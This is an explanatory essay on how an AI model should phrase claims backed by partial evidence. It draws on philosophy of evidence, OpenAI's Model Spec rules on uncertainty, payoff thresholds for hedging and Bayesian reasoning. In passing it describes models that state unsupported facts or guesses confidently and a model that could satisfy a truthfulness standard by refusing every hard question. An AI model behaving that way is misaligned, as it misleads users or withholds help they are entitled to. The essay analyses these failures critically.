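# Partial Evidence and What an Honest AI Model Should Assert

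## What does it mean for a claim to be partly supported?

Language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in fluent declarative sentences. Some of those sentences rest on strong evidence and some on none, but many have only partial support, such as a single study or a secondhand report. When support is partial, a model can state the claim outright, qualify it, make a more modest claim or decline to answer, and people who set honesty standards for AI have to decide which of these they want. The problem is much older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evidence* (2006) quotes David Hume's view that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence.

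In an invented example, researchers study 4,000 people over 65 and find 30% more falls among those who take a certain sleep medicine than among those who do not. The study is observational, meaning the researchers recorded who took the medicine but did not assign it. A user then asks a language model whether the medicine causes falls, and this study is the only evidence the model has. The 30% figure is realistic. *Association of benzodiazepine and Z-drug use with the risk of hospitalisation*, a study by researchers in Taiwan, compared 2,238 older people hospitalised after falls with matched people who were not. Current use of two common classes of sleep medicine was associated with 24% and 32% higher odds of being hospitalised after a fall.

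### The basic terms

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Claims differ in strength, meaning how much has to hold for them to be true. For example, "the medicine causes falls" is stronger than "people who take the medicine fall more often" because it adds a cause. Wider scope, greater certainty, a specific date and a more precise number also make a claim stronger.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* describes evidence for or against a claim as, roughly, any information relevant to its truth or falsity. A body of evidence supports a claim when it gives reason to accept it, and this support comes in degrees. How well a claim is supported depends on all the information the speaker has. If a man says his name is Fritz, his word is a good reason to believe him until one learns that he is a habitual liar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example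 to separate two ways in which new evidence can defeat old. Learning that the man lies breaks the link between his word and his name, whereas a credible witness who says he is called Leopold provides direct evidence against the claim. In the sleep-medicine case, a discovery that the researchers had miscounted the falls would defeat the evidence in the first way, and a large trial that found no extra falls would defeat it in the second. Gardiner (2021), in *Evidence*, notes that background knowledge also changes which inferences a piece of evidence justifies, so a doctor who knows that bad sleepers fall more often anyway will infer less from the study than a layperson might.

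To assert something is to claim that it is the case. Guesses and conjectures also present their content as true in some sense, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion* classes them as weaker acts. A plain assertion is a declarative statement without qualification. Listeners infer that the speaker has sufficient evidence for it, because ordinary conversation follows a rule, made explicit by the philosopher Paul Grice, against saying things without such evidence. A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the speaker's commitment, such as "probably", "I think" or "one study suggests". Attribution links a statement to a source that is meant to support it, though the source may support it only partly or not at all.

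Credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Whether a language model has beliefs is disputed. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, denies that it does and proposes judging a model's output by its function as a claim that people will rely on. In practice, researchers measure a stand-in for credence. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods into those that use the probabilities a model assigns to words as it generates them, those that check whether answers agree with one another, and those that ask the model to state its confidence.

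Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements are true. In DeVilling's example, a model reports 70% confidence on each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", and a user who sees only that sentence cannot tell that such answers are wrong 30% of the time.

### Truth, confidence and support

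People often confuse confidence, evidence and truth because the three coincide in easy cases. Most people are sure that Paris is the capital of France, they have excellent evidence for it, and it is true. In harder cases, one can be present without the others.

A claim can be true even if nobody has any evidence for it. *Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee, 1985), which defends the view that evidence alone decides which beliefs are justified, gives the example of whether the number of ducks in the world is even or odd. It must be one or the other, but our evidence favours neither, so the fitting attitude is to suspend judgment. Someone who says the number is even has no support for that claim, even if it happens to be true.

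A claim can also have strong support and be false. In 1921 the biologist Theophilus Painter concluded that human cells contain 48 chromosomes. According to *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, at least 40 studies confirmed the number over the following decades. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan showed that the correct number is 46. A teacher who said "48" in 1950 was wrong but not unreasonable. The support was perhaps weaker than one would expect from 40 studies, since Painter had noted in 1923 that the best cells showed only 46.

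Medicine has many more reversals. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, reviewed about 3,000 randomized trials and identified 396 in which an established practice proved no better than an older or lesser standard of care, roughly a quarter of the trials that tested established practices. Not every established practice had been well supported. Stroke guidelines, for example, recommended compression stockings although few trials had examined them in patients who had just had a stroke. The list is still useful for separating the strength of evidence from truth. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, took 395 claims from it, labeled each one "false", and also gave it the evidence grade it appeared to merit before its reversal, usually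 "high".

A claim can also be true by luck. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a model that does not know someone's birthday and answers "September 10", which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If it is right, the user has received a confident, true statement with no support, and the answer earns full marks on a test that counts only correct answers. Feldman and Conee hold that a person who recklessly believes something unsubstantiated and happens to be right still has an unjustified belief.

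Definitions of honesty for AI models differ in which of the three they track. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* evaluates honesty by whether a model's confidence matches its actual ability, and notes that researchers typically measure ability by the correctness of answers. This evaluation does not consider support. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, define epistemic honesty as representing one's claims in proportion to one's actual justification. Their definition allows a dishonest model to be right most of the time and an honest one to be wrong occasionally.

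### Four ways support can be partial

A claim is partly supported when the evidence backs only part of it, backs a weaker version of it, or makes it more likely without settling it. Evaluators tend to use a single label for all three cases. The rubric in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), for instance, gives a claim 2 points for full support, 1 for partial support and 0 for none, with separate categories for evidence that nobody can assess and for claims that come with no evidence. A score of 1 can mean any of the three cases or a combination of them.

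The simplest partly supported claim is a compound one in which the evidence supports only some parts. Suppose a model writes that users of a sleep medicine had 30% more falls, most of them at night. If the study found the 30% increase but didn't record when the falls happened, it supports only the first part of the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tested how well models support clinical claims with verbatim quotes, found many claims that added something their quotes did not establish. Often the missing evidence was in text the model had read but not quoted, so the claim was supported and only its attribution was incomplete.

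Evidence can also raise the probability of a claim without settling it. The philosopher J. L. Austin's example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a pig that is out of sight. Pig-like marks on the ground are some evidence of a pig, buckets of pig food are a bit more, and the noises and smell may be better still, but none of them settles the question as seeing the pig would. The sleep-medicine study provides this kind of evidence. We would expect extra falls among users if the medicine caused falls, but we might also expect them if it did not, because people who take sleep medicines tend to sleep badly and bad sleepers fall more. Min, Nadpara and Slattum (2016), in *The Association between Sleep Problems, Sleep Medication Use, and Falls*, analysed survey answers from 9,843 Americans aged 65 or older and found 13% higher odds of a fall among those with sleep problems, after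 adjusting for other risk factors. They also discuss an earlier study in which people with insomnia who took no sleep medicine had the highest risk of all.

Other data again link the medicines to falls. In *Insomnia, Benzodiazepine Use, and Falls among Residents in Long-term Care Facilities*, researchers followed 605 residents for a year. Insomnia and sleep medicine use were each associated with more falls, regardless of the other. So the causal claim may still be true, but one observational study cannot confirm it.

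The same study gives much better support to the weaker claim that users in this sample fell more often than non-users. Writers often claim more than their evidence supports, and scientists make this mistake as well as machines. Min and colleagues use causal wording in their abstract when they conclude that sleep problems added to sleep medication use "increase the risk of falls". Respondents reported medicines taken in the past two weeks and falls in the past two years, so for many of them the fall may have come before the pills.

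The gap between the two claims can be large. Suissa (2012), in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, recounts how observational studies led doctors to think that hormone therapy after menopause protected the heart. A 1998 pooling of those studies put the risk of coronary heart disease among women on combined therapy at 0.66 times that of other women. In 2002, a randomized trial of more than 16,000 women put it at 1.29 times. Suissa attributes the discrepancy to errors in the way many observational studies counted time on the drug. The trial does not show that combined therapy raises the risk for all women, because most participants began treatment long after menopause, and later analyses suggest that the risk may differ for women who start earlier, according to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*.

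Finally, support can be indirect, coming from a report, a memory or an inference. Someone who cannot read weather data has good reason to expect rain if they know that a competent meteorologist has read the data and expects rain, though the forecast is only as good as the meteorologist. Inference can also support a claim. *Large Language Model Agents for Evidence Based Genetic Disease Severity Classification* (2026) sorts AI agents' claims into those supported by direct evidence, those validly inferred and those unsupported. Direct evidence covered 72% to 74% of claims, depending on the severity tier, and adding valid inferences brought the total to between 83% and 92%, so a rule that allowed only directly stated facts would have rejected a fair number of sound claims.

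### Four answers to one question

The model in the invented case could answer the user in at least four ways.

- "Yes, it causes falls." This is a plain assertion of the causal claim, with no limit on whom it applies to. The study makes the claim likelier and does not establish it.
- "It probably causes falls." The causal claim is the same, with a hedge. A speaker who says this is still committed to causation being more likely than not, which the study alone may not justify. Theories of hedging differ on whether "probably" changes the content of the claim or only the speaker's commitment to it.
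- "In one observational study of 4,000 people over 65, users had 30% more falls than non-users." This is a plain assertion again, of a weaker claim, and it has full support. It leaves the user's question about cause open.
- "I don't know." This is an abstention. Taken as a remark about causation it is accurate, but it makes no claim about the medicine and withholds a finding that an older person deciding whether to take it would want to hear.

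### Where a language model's evidence comes from

Many philosophers who tie justification to evidence count only a person's own mental states as evidence, and that definition fits a machine poorly. Timothy Williamson, in a chapter for *The Routledge Handbook of Evidence*, argues against such subjective theories even for people. A Holocaust denier may be certain and consistent and still lack evidence, because most of the relevant evidence is public. On a view like his, a model's high confidence does not by itself count as evidence.

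Training data is the largest source of support for a model's claims. A model first learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and as OpenAI points out, nobody has labelled the statements in that text true or false. The model learns frequent patterns well, but not arbitrary facts that appear only rarely, such as a stranger's birthday. It also generally keeps no record of where it learned something. Philosophers call the human version of this the problem of forgotten evidence. Two people may hold the same belief, one originally on good grounds and the other on bad ones, but if both have forgotten their grounds, nothing they can recall distinguishes their cases. A model may likewise repeat a finding from a careful trial and a rumour from a forum in the same tone. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, could still count a model's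 recall as justified on subjects where its track record is good, but the user would need to know that track record to tell which subjects those are.

Retrieved documents are texts that a search system gives the model while it works on an answer. Anyone can check a claim against them, which makes attribution possible. They can also mislead by repetition, since ten news stories about the sleep-medicine study provide only one study's evidence.

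Tool results come from programs the model can call, such as a calculator, a database or a clock. DeVilling reports that in October 2024 a commercial model without access to a clock told a user it was 3:47 PM in Tokyo, and withdrew the answer only when the user objected. A clock result could have fully supported the same claim.

The model's own reasoning adds no new observations. It can show what the other evidence implies, but any weakness in that evidence carries over to the conclusion. For example, to get from "users fell more often" to "the medicine causes falls", the model needs the further premise that users and non-users were otherwise alike, and that premise needs its own support.

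To test epistemic honesty, Şenol and colleagues wrote questions that this evidence is not enough to answer. With retrieval switched off, they asked about things that do not exist, events after a model's training data ends, true but very obscure facts, and values missing from a document given to the model.

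## What do AI honesty standards ask for when evidence is incomplete?

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed explicit standards of truthfulness for AI systems, comparable to the laws against fraud, perjury and defamation that bind people. They distinguished truthfulness (not stating falsehoods) from honesty (not stating what one does not believe). They thought truthfulness was easier to assess because an evaluator can check a statement without working out what the system believes.

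No system can avoid every error, so in "Truthful AI" (2021), Evans et al. proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", roughly statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system should have been able to recognise this. They suggested that institutions evaluate systems before and after release, and they expected the standards to rise over time. They worried that political interests might capture those institutions and use them for censorship.

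Under this standard, a teacher who said in 1950 that human cells contain 48 chromosomes would not be at fault, because the evidence of the time made the claim likely. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday would be at fault even if the guess is right, unless the standard covers only statements that are actually false. But the phrase "unacceptably likely" doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how much risk of error to accept. A 20% risk may be fine in an answer about a film and far too high in one about a drug dose. A model could also meet the standard by refusing to answer every difficult question.

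### OpenAI's rules on uncertainty

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that AI developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave, with little independent guidance on how to write them. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). The version of 27 October 2025 has a section on expressing uncertainty, with sample answers that OpenAI grades as compliant, as having minor issues or as violations. OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target and does not claim that its models already follow it perfectly.

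OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI also changed some default behaviours and retired most of its detailed style guidance. Its release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, does not mention the rules on uncertainty. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The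 commitment to express uncertainty has therefore survived, but the phrases OpenAI recommended in 2025 may not have.

Under the 2025 rules, a model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The words "or should" cover users who would ignore a warning they ought to heed. The model should also consider how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do, so a doubtful answer about a medicine needs a clearer warning than an equally doubtful one about a pop song.

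OpenAI lists five causes of uncertainty:

- limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning
- information that is out of date
- ambiguity about what the user wants
- questions that the nature of the world prevents anyone from answering definitively, such as what would have happened if history had gone differently
- predictions about the future

It then suggests conversational wording for three situations. A model with no leading guess can say "I don't know" or "I'm not sure". A model whose leading guess has a decent chance of being wrong can say "I think", "I believe" or "It might be". If the source of its doubt may matter to the user, the model can name it, as in "If my sources are correct" or "If my information is up to date".

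Only the first two situations are levels of confidence, so a model that has a guess gets a single tier of hedges between "I don't know" and plain assertion. "I think" and "It might be" belong to the same tier, although many people would read "I think" as more confident. The model should also avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer asks for them, which keeps answers natural and avoids false precision. However, a model that is right 45% of the time on one kind of question and 80% of the time on another could say "I think" in both cases, and the user couldn't tell which answer was more likely to be right.

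The whole section is a guideline, the lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority. Developers and users can override a guideline through context alone, so a user who demands a one-word answer has arguably overridden this one.

### Three graded examples

An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a standard formula produces from a piece of text. A tiny change in the text produces a completely different string, so nobody can estimate a hash. In OpenAI's first example, a user asks for the hash of "hello", which appears in many programming tutorials and may be something a model has memorised. OpenAI rates the correct hash alone as compliant, but says the same answer has minor issues if it begins with "If I remember correctly". OpenAI therefore treats needless hedging as a small fault.

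A longer answer is also compliant. In it, the model recommends a dedicated tool, explains that this hash is widespread on the web, and says that it recalls the string. The model admits to relying on memory in both answers, but the grades probably differ because it explains why this memory deserves trust only in the longer one.

If a user asks for the hash of the word "gremlin", which the model has not memorised, the model complies by saying that it isn't sure and that the user should run a tool. Answering "I believe it's" followed by a wrong hash is a violation, and OpenAI considers it worse to give the same wrong hash without a qualification.

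The second example is a question about how many species of megafauna (very large animals such as mammoths) died out in the last ice age. "Over 100" and "100-150" are compliant when the model introduces them with "Estimates suggest", while "127 species" is a violation. The compliant answers are not only hedged but also less precise, so the evidence can support them. OpenAI's general rule is that a model uncertain about a quantity should use round numbers, approximate terms or ranges.

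In the third example, a user asks why the fictional Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation. In the compliant answer, the model attributes one motive to reports, says another "might" be true, and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. Stating a motive as fact is a violation. Replying that it is hard to say and all just speculation is also a violation, because it withholds the reports and so fails to help the user.

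### A ranking without thresholds

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer (an abstention), a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A confident answer here is a plain assertion.

The order is sensible, but a model has to choose its wording before it knows whether it is right. To choose, it needs to know how much better or worse each outcome is than the next, and a ranking does not contain that information. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −0.5 and −2. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average payoffs are:

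- plain assertion: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = 3*p* − 2
- hedge: *p* × 0.7 + (1 − *p*) × (−0.5) = 1.2*p* − 0.5
- abstention: 0

Hedging beats abstention when 1.2*p* is greater than 0.5, or when *p* is above about 0.42. Plain assertion beats hedging when 3*p* − 2 is greater than 1.2*p* − 0.5, or when *p* is above about 0.83. At a probability of 0.6, a hedge averages 0.22 and a plain assertion averages −0.2.

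Hedging loses 0.3 if the answer is right and gains 1.5 if it is wrong. Because the gain is five times the loss, a hedge is worth adding unless the answer is more than five times as likely to be right as wrong. The upper threshold is therefore a probability of 0.83.

A model can also look for more evidence before it answers. OpenAI tells its models to use reasoning and tools to become more certain where appropriate. At a probability of 0.6, a search that settled the question would raise the average payoff from 0.22 to 1, so it would be worth making if the search itself reduced the payoff by less than 0.78.

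These results depend on *p* being accurate, so good thresholds are of little use to a badly calibrated model. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to answers that are right only 70% of the time. It will assert them plainly and score 0.1 on average, when hedging would have scored 0.34.

### How stakes change the answer

Raising the penalties for wrong answers, while leaving the rewards for right ones alone, moves both thresholds up. Lowering the penalties moves both down.

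| Penalties for a wrong answer (hedged, plain) | Hedging beats abstention above | Plain assertion beats hedging above |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1, −0.4 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| −0.5, −2 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| −1, −4 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| −2, −8 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

When penalties are highest, a model that is 70% sure should say nothing, and one that is 90% sure should still hedge. In an OpenAI example that fits this pattern, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. Answering "It looks like ibuprofen" is a violation, even though "looks like" is a hedge. To comply, the model should say that the label is hard to read and ask for the name of the medicine.

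The lowest penalties imply that on a trivia question, where mistakes hardly matter, the model should plainly assert anything that is more likely than not. OpenAI's rule of thumb supports the same conclusion, because uncertainty about trivia rarely changes what anyone does. But most philosophical accounts of assertion would require more support. Someone who hears a dozen such answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, will probably end up with about five false beliefs and no warning about any of them.

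High stakes also do not always call for caution. If all the payoffs, for right and wrong answers alike, grow by the same factor, neither threshold changes. Silence can also do harm, since someone over 65 who asks whether a sleep medicine causes falls and gets no answer may keep taking it without asking a doctor. If abstaining has a payoff of −0.3 and the other payoffs stay at their original values, the threshold above which hedging is the better choice falls from 0.42 to about 0.17. OpenAI recognises this concern in another part of the Spec, where it commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.

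The payoffs also depend on how people react to hedges. Suppose users act on "it's probably safe" almost as readily as on "it's safe", so that a hedged wrong answer has a payoff of −1.8 and a plain wrong answer still has a payoff of −2. OpenAI's ranking is unchanged, but hedging is now never the best choice, and the model should abstain when *p* is below about 0.67 and assert plainly when it is above. Two developers could therefore adopt the same ranking, yet one could train a model that hedges half its answers and the other a model that never hedges.

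### Luck and effort

The ranking is based on how an answer turned out, so a lucky guess at a stranger's birthday ranks highest. If a model has good evidence for a claim, says "I think," and turns out to be wrong, it ranks below a model that stayed silent.

The payoffs partly correct for this. Before the answer is known, a 1-in-365 guess stated plainly has an average payoff of about −1.99, so a model that chose answers by their average payoff would never make it. Luck also tends to cancel out over a test with thousands of questions, which is why scoring rules that penalise wrong answers can discourage guessing. But an evaluator cannot tell from the score on a single answer whether the model was justified in giving it, and has to look at the evidence the model had.

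OpenAI's grades do not match the ranking exactly. In an example based on a difficult math competition problem, a model that tries two approaches and admits that it failed is graded as having minor issues. A model that reaches a flawed answer but points out an assumption it isn't sure of gets the same grade, although the ranking places giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong one. Some outcomes have to share a grade because there are only three grades for five outcomes. A model that simply declares the question too hard commits a violation, even though it also gives no answer. OpenAI evidently cares whether the model made an effort, which the ranking does not take into account.

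### Where the rules recognise degrees of support

The Acme answer comes closest to matching wording to evidence, because the model words each part according to the kind of support it has. Still, a user who reads "there are reports" cannot tell whether the reports are independent of one another. The sample answer names no source the user could check, and OpenAI does not ask the model to judge how reliable the reports are.

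Another example shows what can go wrong when a rule deals with only one cause of uncertainty. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. The compliant answer uses a web search and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025, based on United Nations data. The violation cites the 2022 census and gives 6,109,644 as the current figure, which OpenAI objects is probably out of date. But the newer figure is 14% higher, and for the population to grow that much in three years or less, it would have had to grow by more than 4% a year, far faster than most countries grow. The two sources probably disagree about how many people there are, and a user would want to know that. The compliant answer doesn't mention the disagreement, and it gives the estimate to seven digits despite OpenAI's own advice to round uncertain quantities.

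Practical considerations, as well as evidence, shape the recommended wording. Under OpenAI's rules, a model asked whether it is conscious should acknowledge that the question is open, and both a flat yes and a flat no are violations. OpenAI believes this default reflects the scientific consensus, and also calls it a practical choice, partly because it is safer for people learning about AI and easy for researchers to remove.

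The doubt in the sleep-medicine question comes from the evidence, a single observational study, and does not fit neatly under any of the five causes of uncertainty. A model could know exactly what the study found, have up-to-date information and understand the user perfectly, and the doubt would remain. A large randomized trial could settle the question, so it is not unanswerable in principle. One could stretch "lack of sufficient information" to cover this case, but a model that then said "I think it causes falls" would present a gap in the research as a gap in its own knowledge, and the user would not learn that nobody has run the trial.

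The ranking also assumes that the model has one answer, either right or wrong, and only has to decide how confidently to give it. In the sleep-medicine case, the model could instead report only what the study found. An evaluator could reasonably score that weaker claim as a confident right answer, which is the best outcome in the ranking. Because the user asked about cause, an evaluator could also reasonably score it as no answer.

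## How can the strength of evidence be measured?

The thresholds for hedging and plain assertion all depend on *p*, the probability that an answer is right. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change that probability. In its odds form, the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

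Suppose a medicine is suspected of causing falls, and one in five suspected side effects of this kind turns out to be real. The claim that the medicine causes falls then starts with a probability of 0.2. A study produces a result that is six times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. This multiplies the odds by six, from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a probability of 0.6. The study is strong evidence for the claim and triples its probability, but the claim still has a 40% chance of being false.

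Evidence can also count against a claim that remains very likely. Suppose that, after good trials, the probability that another medicine causes drowsiness is 0.95. A small new study then finds no drowsiness, a result half as probable if the medicine causes drowsiness as if it doesn't. The odds that it causes drowsiness fall from 19:1 to 9.5:1, and the probability falls from 0.95 to about 0.90.

Whether a source supports a claim is a different question from whether the claim is probably true. Support depends on the likelihood ratio, while the claim's probability also depends on everything else one knows. Someone checking a citation only needs to know whether the source supports the claim, but someone deciding whether to take a pill needs to know whether the claim is probably true. A model that reads one page and says "probably" is stating a probability when it has only assessed how well that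 page supports the claim.

### What a likelihood ratio depends on

A likelihood ratio compares two probabilities, and people often consider only one of them. In the sleep-medicine case, bad sleep makes extra falls among users fairly probable even if the medicine is harmless. If the probability of extra falls is 0.6 when the medicine causes falls and 0.3 when it does not, the ratio is only 2, and a prior of 0.2 rises to 0.33. A randomized trial assigns the medicine at random, so bad sleepers should be about equally common in both groups. The probability of seeing extra falls with a harmless medicine might then be 0.05. If the other probability is still 0.6, the ratio would be 12, and the same 30% increase in falls would raise the prior from 0.2 to 0.75.

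The likelihood ratio also depends on how specific the claim is. A study that finds 30% more falls can support the claim that the medicine causes falls but count against the claim that it triples the risk, because the result fits a slight increase much better than a tripling. The claim that the medicine causes falls covers many possible effect sizes, and its likelihood ratio is an average over them, which requires judging how plausible each size was before the study.

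The statistician I. J. Good preferred the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and his *Weight of Evidence* surveys the history of this measure. Its main convenience, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, is that logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In decibans, a unit that goes back to Alan Turing, a likelihood ratio of 10 is 10, a ratio of 6 is about 7.8 and a ratio of 0.5 is about −3. A claim that starts at −6 decibans (a probability of 0.2) and gains 7.8 ends at 1.8 (a probability of 0.6). Good called this quantity the weight of evidence, but most philosophers use that phrase for the amount of relevant evidence, which is what "weight" means here.

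Bayes' rule does not supply the prior. Subjective Bayesians let people start from their own credences, as long as they are consistent, so two people with the same evidence can reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. Climenhaga argues in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief* that the probability of a hypothesis on the available evidence is how far that evidence supports it, whatever anyone believes. The economist John Maynard Keynes held a similar view. Peden (2021) explains in *Probability and arguments* that Keynes took probability to be a logical relation between a hypothesis and evidence, much like the relation between the premises and conclusion of a valid argument.

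This view suits language models because it gives "probably" a meaning that does not require the model to have beliefs. But it makes the missing prior harder to find, since there is now supposed to be a correct one, and nobody knows how to calculate it for most questions people ask a chatbot.

### Balance, weight and specificity

Even an accurate probability doesn't show how much evidence there is or whether it conflicts. Suppose one trial of a medicine has a likelihood ratio of 10 and an equally good trial has a ratio of 0.1. Their product is 1, so the probability is the same as it was before either trial. A user would still want to know whether trials have produced conflicting results or no one has run any.

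The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes three dimensions of a body of evidence. Balance is how decisively the evidence favours a claim over its denial. Weight is how much relevant evidence there is. Specificity is how well the evidence discriminates between the claim and its alternatives. Two conflicting trials have an even balance and considerable weight. Adding 10,000 people to an observational study of sleep medicines would give it more weight but hardly more specificity, because the study still wouldn't separate the effect of the pills from the effect of bad sleep.

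The weight of evidence is easiest to see in samples. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a treatment works and initially considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

| Results so far | Estimate | 95% range for the true rate | Estimate after three more failures |
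|---|---|---|---|
| 7 successes in 10 | 0.67 | 0.39 to 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 700 successes in 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.70 |

The two estimates are close, but three failures would lower the first almost to 50% and barely change the second. A model that says "about 70%" in both cases doesn't tell the user which estimate a few new results could change substantially. In medicine and climate science, researchers address this by using grading scales to rate the evidence itself, as well as stating what it favours.

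Keynes called this second quantity the weight of an argument. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, uses a weather forecast to show how weight differs from probability. A forecast that tomorrow will be calm lowers the probability of wind but increases the weight of the evidence about wind.

One could try to ignore weight. According to Peden's account of Keynes's followers, the philosopher Frederick Benenson set probabilities equal to the frequencies in the available samples, whatever their size. If the only known case was a success, the next case would have a probability of 1 of being a success. To avoid absurd conclusions, Benenson added that only large samples should guide belief, but did not say how large. Peden objects that this discards small samples, which are still weak evidence.

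Keynes assumed that weight can only increase as relevant evidence comes in. The philosopher Brian Weatherson disagrees, and Peden sides with Weatherson. In a poker game, a player who knows nothing about an opponent's five cards can calculate that the chance of a straight flush is 40 in 2,598,960. If the opponent then smiles oddly and raises the bet, the player has learned something relevant but can no longer put a precise figure on the chance. Peden adds the case of someone drawing a ticket from an urn that holds 100 tickets, 10 of them blue. A ticket drawn at random has a 0.1 chance of being blue. The person then learns that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where between 20% and 100% of the tickets are blue.

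Peden defends a measure of weight based on a proposal by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who represented probabilities as ranges. If the probability of a claim lies between *x* and *y*, its weight is 1 − (*y* − *x*). In the urn example, weight falls from 1 to 0.2. Something similar may happen in a conversation with a model. A statistic about all patients can support a precise answer, but that answer can become indefensible if a follow-up question reveals that the patient has an unusual condition.

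### Chains and copies

Much of a model's evidence reaches it through several steps, and each step can fail. Suppose a study can help answer a user's question only if the researchers counted correctly, the study's summary matches its data, a news article matches the summary, the model has recalled the article correctly, and the finding applies to people like the user. If each condition has a probability of 0.9 and they are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. For that probability to reach 0.9, each condition would need a probability of about 0.98.

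If the five steps together would guarantee the claim, 0.59 is the minimum probability that the claim is true, because a claim can be true even when the argument for it fails. The figure may also be different if the steps are linked. The probability that all five hold can be as high as 0.9 if they tend to fail together, and as low as 0.5 if they tend to fail in different cases.

Hearsay weakens a likelihood ratio in a similar way. Suppose a study would find extra falls with a probability of 0.6 if the medicine causes them and 0.1 if it does not, a ratio of 6. The model has read only a forum post about the study. Posts of this kind report extra falls 80% of the time when the study found them and 20% of the time when it did not. The probability that the post reports extra falls is then 0.56 if the medicine causes them and 0.26 if it does not. The ratio drops from 6 to about 2.2, so the post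 raises a prior of 0.2 to 0.35, while the study itself would have raised it to 0.6.

Language models discount hearsay to some extent. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 model set-ups on everyday scenarios in which a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival makes rain less likely. The models estimated the probability of the conclusion before and after seeing the new sentence, which began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". On average, every set-up's estimates moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of the 15, they moved 2 to 9 points less for hearsay.

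It is unknown whether that discount is large enough, because the scenarios define which direction a model should move but not how far. Part of the discount also looks like confusion. Jhang found that in seven of the set-ups, hearsay made models more likely to move in the wrong direction, whereas a doubtful report of good evidence should usually have a smaller effect. Some of these reversals may be reasonable, since "someone said that" can hint that the speaker disbelieves the report.

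Copies create the opposite problem. If ten independent reports each have a likelihood ratio of 2, their combined ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises a claim's probability from 0.2 to 0.996. If nine of them are copies of the first, the combined ratio is still about 2, and the probability rises only to 0.33. The copies may add a little, since an editor who reprints a story may have checked it. But a model that searches the web and finds ten pages that agree needs to check where their information came from before treating them as more than one source.

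Reports can depend on one another even if nobody copied anything. Ten research teams could each observe a different group of patients and all fail to account for bad sleep. Once the first study has found extra falls, a second study with the same flaw will probably find them too, whether or not the medicine causes them, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Many of the observational studies of hormone therapy shared a flaw like this.

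Models appear to give repeated claims too much weight. Jhang describes an experiment by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred claims from institutions to claims from individuals and social media. The preference reversed when the less credible source's claim appeared several times.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

When evidence is thin, any precise probability seems arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* uses the example of a claim that global temperature will rise by more than four degrees by 2080. If someone's credence is 0.75, it is hard to see what evidence could justify that number over 0.7497.

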